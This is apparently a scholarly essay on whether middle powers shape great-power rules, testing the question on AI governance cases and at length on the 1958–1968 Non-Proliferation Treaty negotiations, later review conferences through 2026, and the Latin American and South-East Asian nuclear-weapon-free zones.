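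Tran also counts South Korea's top-tier status under the AI Diffusion Framework as a gain. This American rule of January 2025 sorted countries by their access to AI chips. Seventeen other partners received the same status, and Washington announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Korean case did not involve certifying AI or helping the rivals verify anything. South Korea had factories, investment and political loyalty that Washington valued, so the case is better evidence about withholding.

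*Selective alignment*, Tran's second strategy, means working with different partners on different subjects without joining either camp. Singapore can do this more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in data networks, software and rules, which are cheaper to adapt than chip factories. Undersea cables and the data centres of American cloud companies also make it a hub for Southeast Asia. Its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework sets out how organizations should manage AI, and Tran reports that industry groups have adopted it as a template. Tran argues that others rely on Singapore's audits and certificates because they cannot inspect the systems themselves.

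This is the case closest to Tran's theory, but the adopters named are industry groups. Tran cites no instance in which Washington or Beijing accepted a Singaporean certificate about the other's AI, or changed a system because of one. Singapore has achieved more by negotiating texts. With Australia and Japan, it led work on an interim e-commerce agreement among World Trade Organization members. China signed in March 2026, while the United States took part in the talks but did not sign, according to the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures*. China therefore accepted a text that third countries had steered, on a subject where common rules directly benefit participants commercially.

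Third countries have achieved less by offering a venue. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, South Korea and Singapore hosted a 2024 summit on responsible military AI, part of a series that the Netherlands began in 2023. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) credits the summits with practical work on safeguards but finds that the absence of major powers limits their influence.

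India illustrates *normative intermediation*, which means changing how other governments define the problem. Tran argues that India used its 2023 G20 presidency to move discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, with slogans such as "AI for All". Powerful states then had to adopt this language to keep their legitimacy, and it appeared in later negotiations.

However, the G20's 2019 AI principles, which predate the Indian presidency, already included inclusive growth and sustainable development. Tran does not use successive drafts to show what the United States or China wanted before India intervened, or name a policy that either changed afterwards. India itself joined Pax Silica in 2026 and eased its restrictions on Chinese technology a few weeks later, according to the Quincy Institute. This hedging succeeded in giving India more choice, but it required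 nothing of either rival.

Tran does not claim to offer a full causal theory or assume that the three governments planned their strategies. The cases show that third countries are active and that some have gained from it. The Korean case shows a temporary effect on American conduct, but none of the cases shows a rule that restrained either rival. The Quincy Institute identified 186 instances of technology cooperation among middle powers between 2020 and July 2025, but its database excludes any arrangement that involves the United States or China, so the total cannot show influence on them.

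### What the record should show

Older disputes allow a better test because their archives are open and their outcomes are known. The table follows the order of the six predictions from the view that the leading powers decide.

| Matter | If withholding works | If supplying works |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | It contains a costly concession that a leading power had refused until a third country held something back. | It contains a method or compromise that a third country devised and that both rivals accepted after failing to agree alone. |
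| Payment for consent | The powers make substantial promises and keep them while third countries can still withdraw. | The powers pay little, but they go on using the service after they sign. |
| A majority outvotes a leading power | The power returns and accepts the rule, because staying out costs it markets or partners. | The vote settles little until a third country finds wording that the power will sign. |
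| Compatibility disputes | Smaller countries get their own terms by buying together or by controlling a scarce component. | Engineers from third countries get a solution into the standard that neither bloc had proposed. |
| Limits on weapons | The rivals accept limits they had rejected, soon after third countries threaten to refuse a treaty or build the weapon themselves. | Rivals that already want a limit agree on a stricter one, or agree sooner, once outsiders can help to detect cheating. |
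| Matters a leading power considers vital | Third countries stay together under retaliation, and the power gives way. | The power admits outside experts and acts on their findings even when these go against it. |

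## Did the superpowers need other countries' signatures? The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958–1968

The NPT lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, while every other member promises never to build or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both came to want this rule and wrote most of the text together. But it would achieve little unless the states that could build a bomb signed the treaty. Ten years passed between Ireland's first proposal and the vote that opened the treaty for signature. Many of the drafts, telegrams and meeting notes from that period are now public, so historians can compare what other countries asked for with what they got.

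### The Irish resolutions

In September 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A month earlier, after American and British troops landed in Lebanon and Jordan, he had proposed that the whole Middle East become neutral and do without atomic weapons, as the historian Jonathan Hunt recounts in Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*. That plan failed. Then China shelled islands held by Taiwan, and Aiken applied the nuclear part of the plan to the whole world. Under his proposal, states with nuclear weapons would not supply them, and states without them would neither acquire nor make them. He feared that one obsolete bomb in the hands of a small, desperate country could set off a general war.

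Argentina's delegate objected that such a pact would legally endorse inequality. India was also unenthusiastic, partly because it was already sponsoring three rival resolutions.

The Western powers had proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons before Ireland did, as part of a disarmament package in August 1957. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a declassified internal history, Washington did not want to treat the ban separately because it feared that an agreement would interfere with NATO's nuclear defences or that Moscow would evade it. The United States reluctantly supported an Irish resolution in 1959 and voted against another in 1960, when Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway broke with most of NATO to support it. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a third version, which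 called for a treaty under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and other states would not make them or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT follow this formula.

Ireland had made one item in a Western package a separate subject and drafted a resolution that both superpowers could vote for, largely because they interpreted it differently. Washington believed the resolution allowed it to station American weapons on allied soil and to create a multilateral force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that several allies would own and crew together. Moscow thought this fleet would bring West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons and wanted a treaty that would rule it out. The disagreement lasted another five years.

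### Eight seats in Geneva

The two superpowers agreed to set up the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) in 1961. It had five members from NATO, though France never took its seat, and five from the Warsaw Pact. The eight non-aligned members were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Any delegation could speak on any subject, but attempts to create working groups failed. The American and Soviet representatives were permanent co-chairmen and drafted texts in private meetings, so the eight could only comment on them.

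The eight had their best opportunity while the superpowers had no joint text. In 1965 each superpower offered its own draft. As a retrospective in the IAEA Bulletin explains, the American draft banned the transfer of weapons to the national control of a non-nuclear state but left open their supply to a group of countries. The Soviet draft barred non-nuclear countries from any share in owning, controlling or using them. While the superpowers argued, the eight agreed in a memorandum that a treaty was a means to an end, and that steps to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles should accompany or follow it. That November the General Assembly adopted their principles as resolution 2028, which called for a treaty that had no loopholes, left regional nuclear-free zones alone, and contained "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

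The word "balance" hid a disagreement among the eight. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, had argued in August that a treaty should deal first with the countries already producing nuclear weapons. The resolution did not go that far, and Hunt considers it a watered-down version of India's position. It was still useful because it gave every later demand for a concession a basis in a text the superpowers had supported.

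By the end of 1966 Washington had given up the multilateral force, and its allies had settled for consultation on nuclear planning. American weapons could stay on allied territory as long as Americans controlled them. With that dispute over, the superpowers no longer needed anyone's help to agree on Articles I and II.

### From the August draft to the June vote

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts, complete except for Article III, on inspection, which they left blank. If the leading powers decide the outcome, we would expect few changes after that.

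Mexico asked for changes within a month. Its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted countries with advanced nuclear industries to help the others with peaceful nuclear energy as well as recognize their right to it. He also wanted three subjects moved from the preamble, which states aims, into the articles, which create duties. These were disarmament, regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and a service providing peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Castañeda admitted the explosive devices were "nothing other than nuclear bombs", but thought countries giving them up deserved the benefits.

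The co-chairmen agreed on revised versions of all this before the end of the year, but Moscow would not submit them until the two sides had settled the inspection article, according to a later volume of the agency's history from the U.S. Department of State (2018). They therefore appeared together in the draft of 18 January 1968, as Articles IV to VII. Some of Mexico's wording survived almost intact. In its amendment on explosions, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, Mexico asked for help through international bodies with adequate representation for non-nuclear states, without discrimination and at a low charge. The final Article V includes each of these points but also allows bilateral deals, which Sweden had tried to exclude.

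Sweden had more success with Article VI. In February 1968 it proposed that the parties negotiate an end to the arms race "at an early date", and that "disarmament" in the January draft become "nuclear disarmament". The final text has both changes. The August draft had provided for only one review conference, and Sweden wanted one every five years if a majority of members asked for it. The Soviet co-chairman said non-nuclear states had other places to express their views, and suggested a veto for the nuclear powers. The Americans refused because they knew a veto would look bad, and the majority rule went into the treaty.

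The treaty's duration mainly concerned America's allies. The August draft had no time limit, and Italy wanted a chance to leave every twenty-five years. The superpowers agreed that a conference after twenty-five years would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty. The Soviet Union removed an American passage that would have let each member leave then.

When the treaty reached the General Assembly in spring 1968, the American and Soviet delegations were working very closely together, but they still had to win votes from Latin America, which had 24, and Africa, which had 32. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, counted on 80 supporters, and his Soviet counterpart on 60. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Alfonso García Robles, told them that a few changes would bring more than 100. The superpowers agreed to promise exchanges of nuclear equipment and materials as well as information,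 and made smaller changes to Article V and the preamble. They refused to add a reference to the manufacture and perfection of existing weapons, which would have amounted to a freeze. The resolution also "commended" the treaty instead of endorsing it, so a yes vote implied no duty to sign. On 12 June the Assembly adopted the resolution by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, though Hunt counts 94 in favour. Brazil and India abstained.

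| Demand | Who pressed for it | Draft of August 1967 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | Mexico, with wide support | A right to peaceful use and to exchanges of information | Adds exchanges of equipment and materials, and a duty on those able to help |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V) | Mexico; Brazil wanted the right to make its own devices | An aim in the preamble | A promised service, through an international body or bilateral deals; no right to make devices |
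| Disarmament (Article VI) | Mexico and Sweden; West Germany wanted firmer terms | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith, without dates or listed steps |
| Regional zones (Article VII) | Mexico and Brazil | A statement in the preamble | An article protecting the right to create them |
| Reviews (Article VIII) | Sweden, Britain, Italy, Japan, West Germany and others | One conference after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks; they also cover the preamble's aims |
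| Duration (Article X) | Mainly Italy and West Germany | Unlimited | A majority decides on extension after twenty-five years |
| Inspection (Article III) | West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Belgium | Blank | Inspection under agreements that states may negotiate singly or together |
| Test ban | Sweden, with other non-aligned members | Nothing | A reminder in the preamble of an earlier pledge to seek one |
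| Timetable or fixed steps for disarmament | India, Brazil and Romania wanted specific measures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Security guarantees | India, the United Arab Republic, Nigeria and Romania | Nothing | Nothing in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution |

### What the superpowers refused

Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, thought the superpowers had chosen the wrong treaty, because a complete test ban or a halt to the production of nuclear explosives would have kept other countries from starting weapons programmes while also limiting the existing nuclear powers. She could not see why they preferred a pledge that bound only the non-nuclear states and drew so much political criticism. In Geneva she asked how those states could accept an endless obligation while the nuclear states kept escalating without end.

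The superpowers probably wanted to keep developing weapons. Washington welcomed the "moderation and reasonableness" of Sweden's February amendments, one of which recalled in the preamble an earlier promise to seek a test ban. But it told its negotiators to be cautious when discussing the prospects of such a ban, which was losing support in the American government. Proposals by India, Brazil and Romania to list disarmament measures in Article VI also failed, because the co-chairmen would not name any. Moscow thus rejected a proposal from a Warsaw Pact ally, Romania, as well as those from non-aligned countries.

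The gap between words and commitments was clearest on security guarantees. Some countries wanted protection if a nuclear power attacked them, while others wanted a promise that no nuclear power would use its weapons against them. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered such a promise to treaty members with no nuclear weapons on their territory. The offer excluded West Germany, where the United States stationed warheads, and Washington objected that it discriminated against American allies.

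In October 1967 the Americans drafted a Security Council resolution on protection for the treaty's non-nuclear members. According to their instructions, it would create "no new security commitments", but the government needed bargaining leverage to win broad adherence. When the British diplomat Sir Harold Beeley asked whether they meant to imply possible military action without committing to it, William Foster, who led the American delegation, said yes. The Security Council adopted the measure as resolution 255 in 1968. According to CSSS/JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), some states thought it only restated duties already in the UN Charter. The Americans also considered pledging not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about their options in Vietnam, and President Johnson's administration decided against further promises.

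### Eight delegations, but no bloc

The eight non-aligned states might have won more by refusing together. Their deputy heads of delegation discussed doing so on 10 March 1967, at a meeting Sweden had suggested. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group at the Eighteen Nation Committee* (1967) records that Tello of Mexico wanted to agree quickly on a minimum common position, because nothing could be changed once the superpowers had agreed on a draft. Osman of the United Arab Republic refused. His government considered the group an informal gathering, not a bloc, and wanted each delegation to state its position in the full committee. He said he might consider a joint paper at the end of the year. Tello asked why they should not write down what they agreed on, as they had done before, but Osman still refused.

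Tello also told the meeting that he wanted new articles on nuclear energy and regional zones, and Brazil offered wording for the article on zones. Mexico obtained both articles after the joint draft appeared, so Tello had been too pessimistic about changing it. Delegations from India, Egypt, Burma, Sweden and Brazil commented favourably on the Mexican amendments but did not negotiate as a group. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* calls Mexico's diplomats crucial to building consensus, and the drafts support this for Articles IV to VII.

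The eight also wanted different things. The United Arab Republic was concerned about Israel's uninspected reactor at Dimona, and proposed banning non-nuclear countries from helping each other develop a bomb. Brazil wanted to make its own peaceful nuclear explosives, while Sweden wanted international supervision of all such explosions. Brazil's foreign minister, Magalhães Pinto, told the press that the more countries developed the bomb, the less likely anyone was to use it. By the end of 1967 American officials thought that most of the eight favoured a treaty in principle, but that Brazil and India might work against one.

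### Why India refused

India had the strongest security reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. In 1965 India fought Pakistan, which was growing closer to China. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, had argued in early 1964 that only credible guarantees from both superpowers could substitute for even a small Indian arsenal.

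In early 1967 Indira Gandhi's adviser L. K. Jha went to Moscow, Paris, London and Washington to ask for protection against nuclear attack or blackmail. The Soviets proposed that the nuclear powers act through the Security Council if someone attacked a member of the treaty. Neither superpower would go much further, and one Indian commentator described the protection on offer as an umbrella without a handle. The Soviets could not promise in advance to take India's side against China, and the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said the United States had "enough allies as it is". India did not want a military alliance either, since that would have ended its non-alignment.

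By November 1967 India had lost interest in guarantees. One of its diplomats at the UN said privately that events in Vietnam and the Middle East showed that such assurances were meaningless. India still had the objection Trivedi had raised from the start, that the treaty would restrict India permanently while leaving China, which had no intention of signing, free to build more weapons. India abstained in June 1968 and has never signed.

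The United States had already decided not to wait for India's signature. In December 1967 Henry Owen, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, warned Rusk that satisfying India might take as long as satisfying West Germany had. He expected India to want a treaty lasting only five years and separate guarantees from both superpowers. He advised accepting India's absence gracefully, and Foster agreed that the treaty should not wait. India's potential to build a bomb gave it bargaining power, but the superpowers thought it wanted too much. They could go ahead without India, which could then keep the option of building a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful.

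### How American allies rewrote the inspection article

The superpowers took much more trouble over West Germany, Italy and Japan. All three relied on the United States for defence and had the industry to plausibly build a bomb. West Germany mattered most to Moscow. In January 1968 the State Department judged that the Soviets might at first have wanted the treaty mainly as an extra control over West Germany, and had only later come to value it more broadly.

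The dispute over Article III was about who would inspect civilian nuclear plants. Moscow wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, to do it. Six Western European countries, including West Germany, Italy and France, already had their own inspectors under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which owned the nuclear materials used for peaceful purposes in those countries. The Soviets dismissed Euratom's controls as "self-inspection". Euratom's members feared that IAEA inspectors would replace their own and weaken European integration. Italy also worried that France, which would not sign, would escape inspection and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours.

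On 1 September 1967 the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise. Non-nuclear members would accept IAEA inspection, but they could make agreements with the agency "together with other States". This would let the IAEA negotiate with Euratom, although the text would not mention Euratom by name. Inspection would follow nuclear material wherever it went and cover the facilities containing it.

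Foster thought this was the best compromise available, but the allies disagreed. The West Germans said the text did not clearly allow the IAEA to check Euratom's system instead of imposing its own. The Italians wanted five years to arrange inspections, not two. Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing procedures and feared that the treaty would freeze them. The Americans handled all these objections, consulting their allies in NATO's council and then going back to Roshchin. When France's foreign minister insisted that Euratom could not act without French participation, Washington instructed its ambassador in Bonn, George McGhee, to seek West German help. McGhee asked Washington to reconsider because he thought the Germans would ignore such appeals. They held the Americans responsible for the state of the treaty and expected them to negotiate a way out.

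The American formula of 2 November changed the opening sentence so that each non-nuclear member would accept inspections "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA, leaving the details for later negotiation. It also dropped the separate sentence extending the procedures to facilities. Moscow held out for two and a half months, then accepted the formula in January on condition that the Americans state publicly that any agreement must enable the IAEA to give assurance that nobody was diverting material. The American statement also said that the agency should make appropriate use of existing records and controls to avoid duplication. That satisfied the allies on the main point.

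The concession affected what inspectors did. The IAEA's model agreement of 1971 was a compromise between states that wanted effective warning of cheating and industrial states that wanted little interference in their nuclear plants. It concentrated on declared materials and known facilities. Euratom's members negotiated a collective agreement, and Japan, which did not ratify the treaty until 1976, sought equally favourable terms. The weakness of this approach became obvious in 1991, when inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret programme that the system had not been designed to find.

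### Did the allies win more?

The allies got more of what they asked for on inspection than the non-aligned got on disarmament. Both superpowers accepted an inspection procedure that one of them had resisted, and it later shaped inspection around the world. The United States and Britain also offered to accept inspection of their own peaceful nuclear plants, to answer complaints that the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons. Myrdal had wanted such inspection to be compulsory for all the nuclear powers, but the offer was voluntary and made mainly to reassure the allies.

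The Soviet Union badly wanted West Germany's signature, and the United States would not agree to a text that its main allies rejected. West Germany could therefore press the Soviet Union through the United States instead of negotiating with the Soviets directly. India's nuclear capability also worried both superpowers, but neither would delay the treaty for India's sake.

Dependence also limited the allies. In Lottaz and Iwama's volume, Iwama concludes that American opposition was probably the main reason countries such as West Germany and Japan did not build their own weapons. Japanese leaders decided that a few bombs would give little protection and were not worth a quarrel with Washington. West Germany had to give up hope of part-ownership of a NATO force, and it did not get a treaty clause against nuclear blackmail. The superpowers also rejected West German, Italian and Spanish proposals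 that the treaty take effect only after countries with advanced nuclear industries had joined. This would have given a few of those countries something close to a veto. The final rule required ratification by the three nuclear signatories and any forty other states.

The allies' main victory limited the inspection they would have to accept themselves, but it did not require either superpower to reduce or stop anything. Italy and West Germany joined the non-aligned countries in asking for regular reviews, and West Germany wanted firmer wording on disarmament, but the allies won no more on disarmament than Sweden did.

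### Signatures bought with promises

American documents leave little doubt that the superpowers made concessions to win support. Washington told NATO that a promise not to use nuclear weapons was "probably" necessary to get many non-aligned signatures. The two governments also opposed a conference of non-nuclear states that Pakistan had proposed and that was due to begin in March 1968, before the treaty was ready. They could not stop it, so Goldberg agreed to support it if its sponsors postponed it until August. American officials later thought that the prospect of the conference had encouraged Moscow to finish the draft in January. The two delegations changed the text again in May, when Goldberg already believed he had 80 votes, almost certainly enough to pass the resolution. They made the May changes to win a large majority, because a treaty meant for nearly every state needed wide support.

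But the superpowers gave up little in most of the concessions. Article VI required the nuclear powers to negotiate, and in January 1964, more than three years before Mexico's amendments, Johnson had already proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, a halt to producing material for weapons and a complete test ban. For Washington at least, the article turned existing policy into a duty to keep negotiating. Castañeda himself called it "an imperfect obligation". The superpowers refused anything that would have limited their weapons directly, and later opened bilateral talks on strategic arms at a time of their choosing. Myrdal called Article VI a promissory note, and suggested that non-nuclear states could treat their own promise as void if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs.

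The record therefore supports the view that the leading powers decide the outcome on one central point, the ban itself in Articles I and II. Washington and Moscow bargained over those articles between themselves and would not reopen them once they had agreed. Most of the changes they accepted elsewhere did not seriously harm their interests. But Drezner's stronger claim, that agreement between the leading powers is enough, does not fit the record. The two superpowers had an agreed draft in August 1967. They then spent ten months negotiating with countries they could not simply outvote or ignore, and accepted new articles that they had not planned.

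Withholding a signature worked best for countries whose signature a superpower particularly wanted and whose protector would not go ahead without them. It achieved less for the non-aligned countries, whose combined votes won articles and phrases. India, which asked for more than the others and did not sign, won nothing in the text. Countries also shaped the treaty by proposing compromises. The ban on spreading nuclear weapons follows Ireland's formula, though the superpowers accepted that wording years before they agreed on its meaning, and several other articles follow Mexico's drafting.

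Non-nuclear states had to give up the right to build nuclear weapons as soon as they joined, while most of what they received in return was due later. By then they could no longer withhold their signatures, and leaving the treaty would have serious consequences. The treaty's twenty-five-year term did give them some later leverage. It took effect in 1970, so in 1995 the nuclear powers would need a majority of members to agree to extend it.

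## Did the promises hold after signature? Treaty reviews, regional zones and the ban treaty

In 1995 the non-nuclear members of the NPT got a second chance to bargain, because the treaty's first term was ending and the nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. Non-nuclear states have also tried to make the nuclear powers keep their promises by declaring regions free of nuclear weapons and, in 2017, by writing a ban treaty without them.

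### The extension conference of 1995

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the members extend the treaty indefinitely, for a fixed period or for several fixed periods. The treaty had 178 members when the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, so a decision needed 90 votes. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted indefinite extension. According to the Acronym Institute's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998), their European allies and many non-aligned states agreed, while China seemed content with any long extension.

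Around 25 non-aligned states, including some of the movement's traditional leaders, preferred a shorter or renewable term. Indonesia and ten others formally proposed rolling extensions of twenty-five years each. But the 25 never united behind a single option, even after non-aligned ministers met in Bandung during the conference. Canada collected more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote.

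South Africa helped make a vote unnecessary. It had built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, which gave it unusual authority on disarmament. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported indefinite extension but proposed pairing it with a statement of principles and a stronger review system. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, worked these ideas into a package with a small group of delegations. On 11 May the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

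The package included a disarmament programme under which members would complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 and negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons. Preparatory meetings, which had dealt mostly with procedure, would now discuss substance. Fourteen Arab states led by Egypt also insisted on a resolution about the Middle East, where Israel had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored the text, which called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Six days before the conference opened, the Security Council had also adopted new assurances for non-nuclear members, much as it had in 1968.

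### Did they give up their strongest lever?

The promises formally held after signature. A twenty-five-year rolling extension would have made the nuclear powers ask for renewal in 2020. After 1995, a dissatisfied member could leave only by giving three months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

But few of the states with this leverage could use it without endangering themselves. If the treaty lapsed, their neighbours would be free to build bombs, and most of them feared that more than they resented American and Russian arsenals. The threat was weaker still because Indonesia's proposal put renewal twenty-five years away. A government that values next year's outcomes at 95 per cent of this year's counts a loss twenty-five years away at about 28 per cent of its size (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). With renewal every five years the figure would be 77 per cent,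 so a shorter term would have put much more pressure on the powers.

The doubters also lacked the votes, but they could still withhold unanimity. The powers wanted unanimity because a treaty that many members had opposed would carry less authority. The doubters got the package in return, and it was probably better than anything they could have gained by losing a vote. Even so, some non-aligned members felt cheated afterwards. The Acronym Institute lists their anger, and the "victory arrogance" of the nuclear powers, among the possible reasons why the conference could not agree on a final declaration about the treaty's record.

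The new reviews began badly for the non-nuclear states. At the first preparatory meeting, in 1997, Britain's ambassador argued that such meetings should make few if any concrete recommendations, and the other nuclear powers agreed. Non-nuclear states from every region, including Western ones, responded furiously, but their unity did not last. South Africa and Egypt had secured a recommendation to set aside time for certain subjects at the next meeting, and Mexico held out against it late into the final night because disarmament was not one of those subjects. The recommendation survived only as a statement read by the chairman.

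By 1998 the United States held that non-nuclear states had no role in negotiations to reduce nuclear weapons, though they could help create the right conditions, according to the Acronym Institute's second 1998 report on the review process. Canada, an American ally, offered a draft statement encouraging the United States and Russia to revive their stalled arms talks, but both opposed it.

### Thirteen steps and three failures

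The next review, in 2000, produced the strongest disarmament text that non-nuclear states have obtained. The New Agenda Coalition, made up of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden, negotiated directly with the five nuclear powers. The resulting document set out thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the powers to eliminate their arsenals, whereas Article VI had only required them to negotiate in good faith.

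The coalition succeeded where the eight non-aligned delegations of 1967 had failed, partly because it agreed on its demands beforehand. It did so even though it had no treaty extension left to withhold, which suggests that the 1995 extension had not ended all bargaining. The powers evidently still wanted a successful conference. But an agreed document from a review conference is a political commitment, and the powers might not keep it.

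| Promise | When made | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | Negotiators finished on time, but the treaty has never entered into force |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 1995; the 2000 text set a five-year target | No treaty |
| Work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995; the 2010 text called for a conference in 2012 | The 2012 conference did not take place |
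| Preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and bring the START II reductions into force | 2000 | The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
| Eliminate nuclear arsenals | 2000, reaffirmed in 2010 | Nine states hold more than 12,000 warheads |

George W. Bush's administration did not consider itself bound by the thirteen steps, and the 2005 conference ended without an agreed result. The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* notes that the 2010 conference was the last to agree on a substantive document.

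In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at the NPT review because of a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia rejected a text that referred to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue deadlocked each of these conferences and the one in 2026, and that reviews should not focus on such issues. That is sensible advice for a chairman, but Egypt and its neighbours could hardly be expected to treat the Middle East resolution as a distraction, because it was part of the deal to extend the treaty in 1995.

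The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May under Vietnam's UN ambassador, Do Hung Viet, who put forward four versions of an outcome document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), paragraph 15 of the last version stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats said that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. Viet did not put the document forward for adoption. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus because there had been no consensus to block, and that he wanted to preserve his neutrality.

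Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names the conflict over Iran as the main cause, but describes it as a symptom of a system already under strain. The disarmament text had lost most of its content before the dispute over Iran blocked its adoption. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association accused the five nuclear powers of intimidating other delegations to keep concrete steps out of the text. According to the association's press release, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, the draft referred to "constructive dialogue" instead of calling on the five powers to negotiate urgently on disarmament. Kimball campaigns for arms control, but the news agency IPS (2026) also found the language on the nuclear states' obligations weaker than in earlier drafts. If adopted,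 the document would have recorded less than the members had agreed to in 1968.

Weak drafts had caused wide disappointment before, in 2015 and 2022, but disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine masked it, Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. The consensus rule gives a non-nuclear state a veto, but the state can use it only to block the document, and an empty document suits the nuclear powers reasonably well.

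Some non-nuclear states tried the courts. In 1996, at the General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases without ruling on disarmament. They split eight to eight in the British case, which the president decided with his casting vote.

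### Two regional zones

Latin American governments began their own negotiations after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought nuclear weapons into the region. García Robles, who later bargained over the NPT, led the talks. The Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, before the superpowers had a joint NPT draft. Its members may not test, make, acquire or receive nuclear weapons, or let anyone else store or deploy them on their territory.

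A regional treaty does not bind outsiders, so the negotiators added two protocols for them to sign. Protocol I covers the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands, which have territories in the region and agree to keep them free of nuclear weapons. In Protocol II, the nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members, a promise that the superpowers refused to put into the NPT.

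All five powers ratified Protocol II: Britain in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979. France was the last to ratify Protocol I, in 1992, and Cuba was the last of the region's 33 states to join the treaty, in 2002. The negotiators had made acceptance fairly easy by letting each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could pass through, and by letting the powers attach statements of interpretation. The United States declared that it would consider a member's pledge broken if that member attacked with a nuclear power's help.

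It is hard to show that the treaty changed the powers' conduct, because the Soviet Union had already withdrawn its missiles from Cuba and neither superpower had much reason to base weapons in the region afterwards. The best test came in 1982, when Britain went to war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. In 2003 the British government admitted that some of its ships had sailed south with nuclear depth charges aboard, but said that none of them had entered the islands' territorial waters and that Britain had therefore respected the treaty. The government had evidently considered the treaty's limits.

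The ten states of South-East Asia signed the Bangkok Treaty in December 1995, and it took effect in 1997. Its protocol asks the same five powers not to use nuclear weapons in the zone or against its members. Three decades later none of the five had signed it, as The Diplomat's *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US Together* (2025) reported, although several had accepted similar commitments in Latin America and Central Asia.

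The Bangkok zone is more demanding because it includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and overlap with China's claims in the South China Sea. A promise not to use nuclear weapons there could affect what American submarines may do in waters they cross regularly. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* attributes the impasse largely to American and French objections, including one to unconditional security promises.

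The tactics of ASEAN, the region's association of states, made the delay worse. In April 2012 ASEAN was looking forward to a signing, but it put the ceremony off after France, Britain and Russia wanted to attach reservations (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013). China had wanted to sign for about a decade, but ASEAN preferred all five nuclear powers to sign together, according to Thai PBS World's *China can set an example for the ASEAN no-nuke treaty*. This allowed the most reluctant power to delay China's signing.

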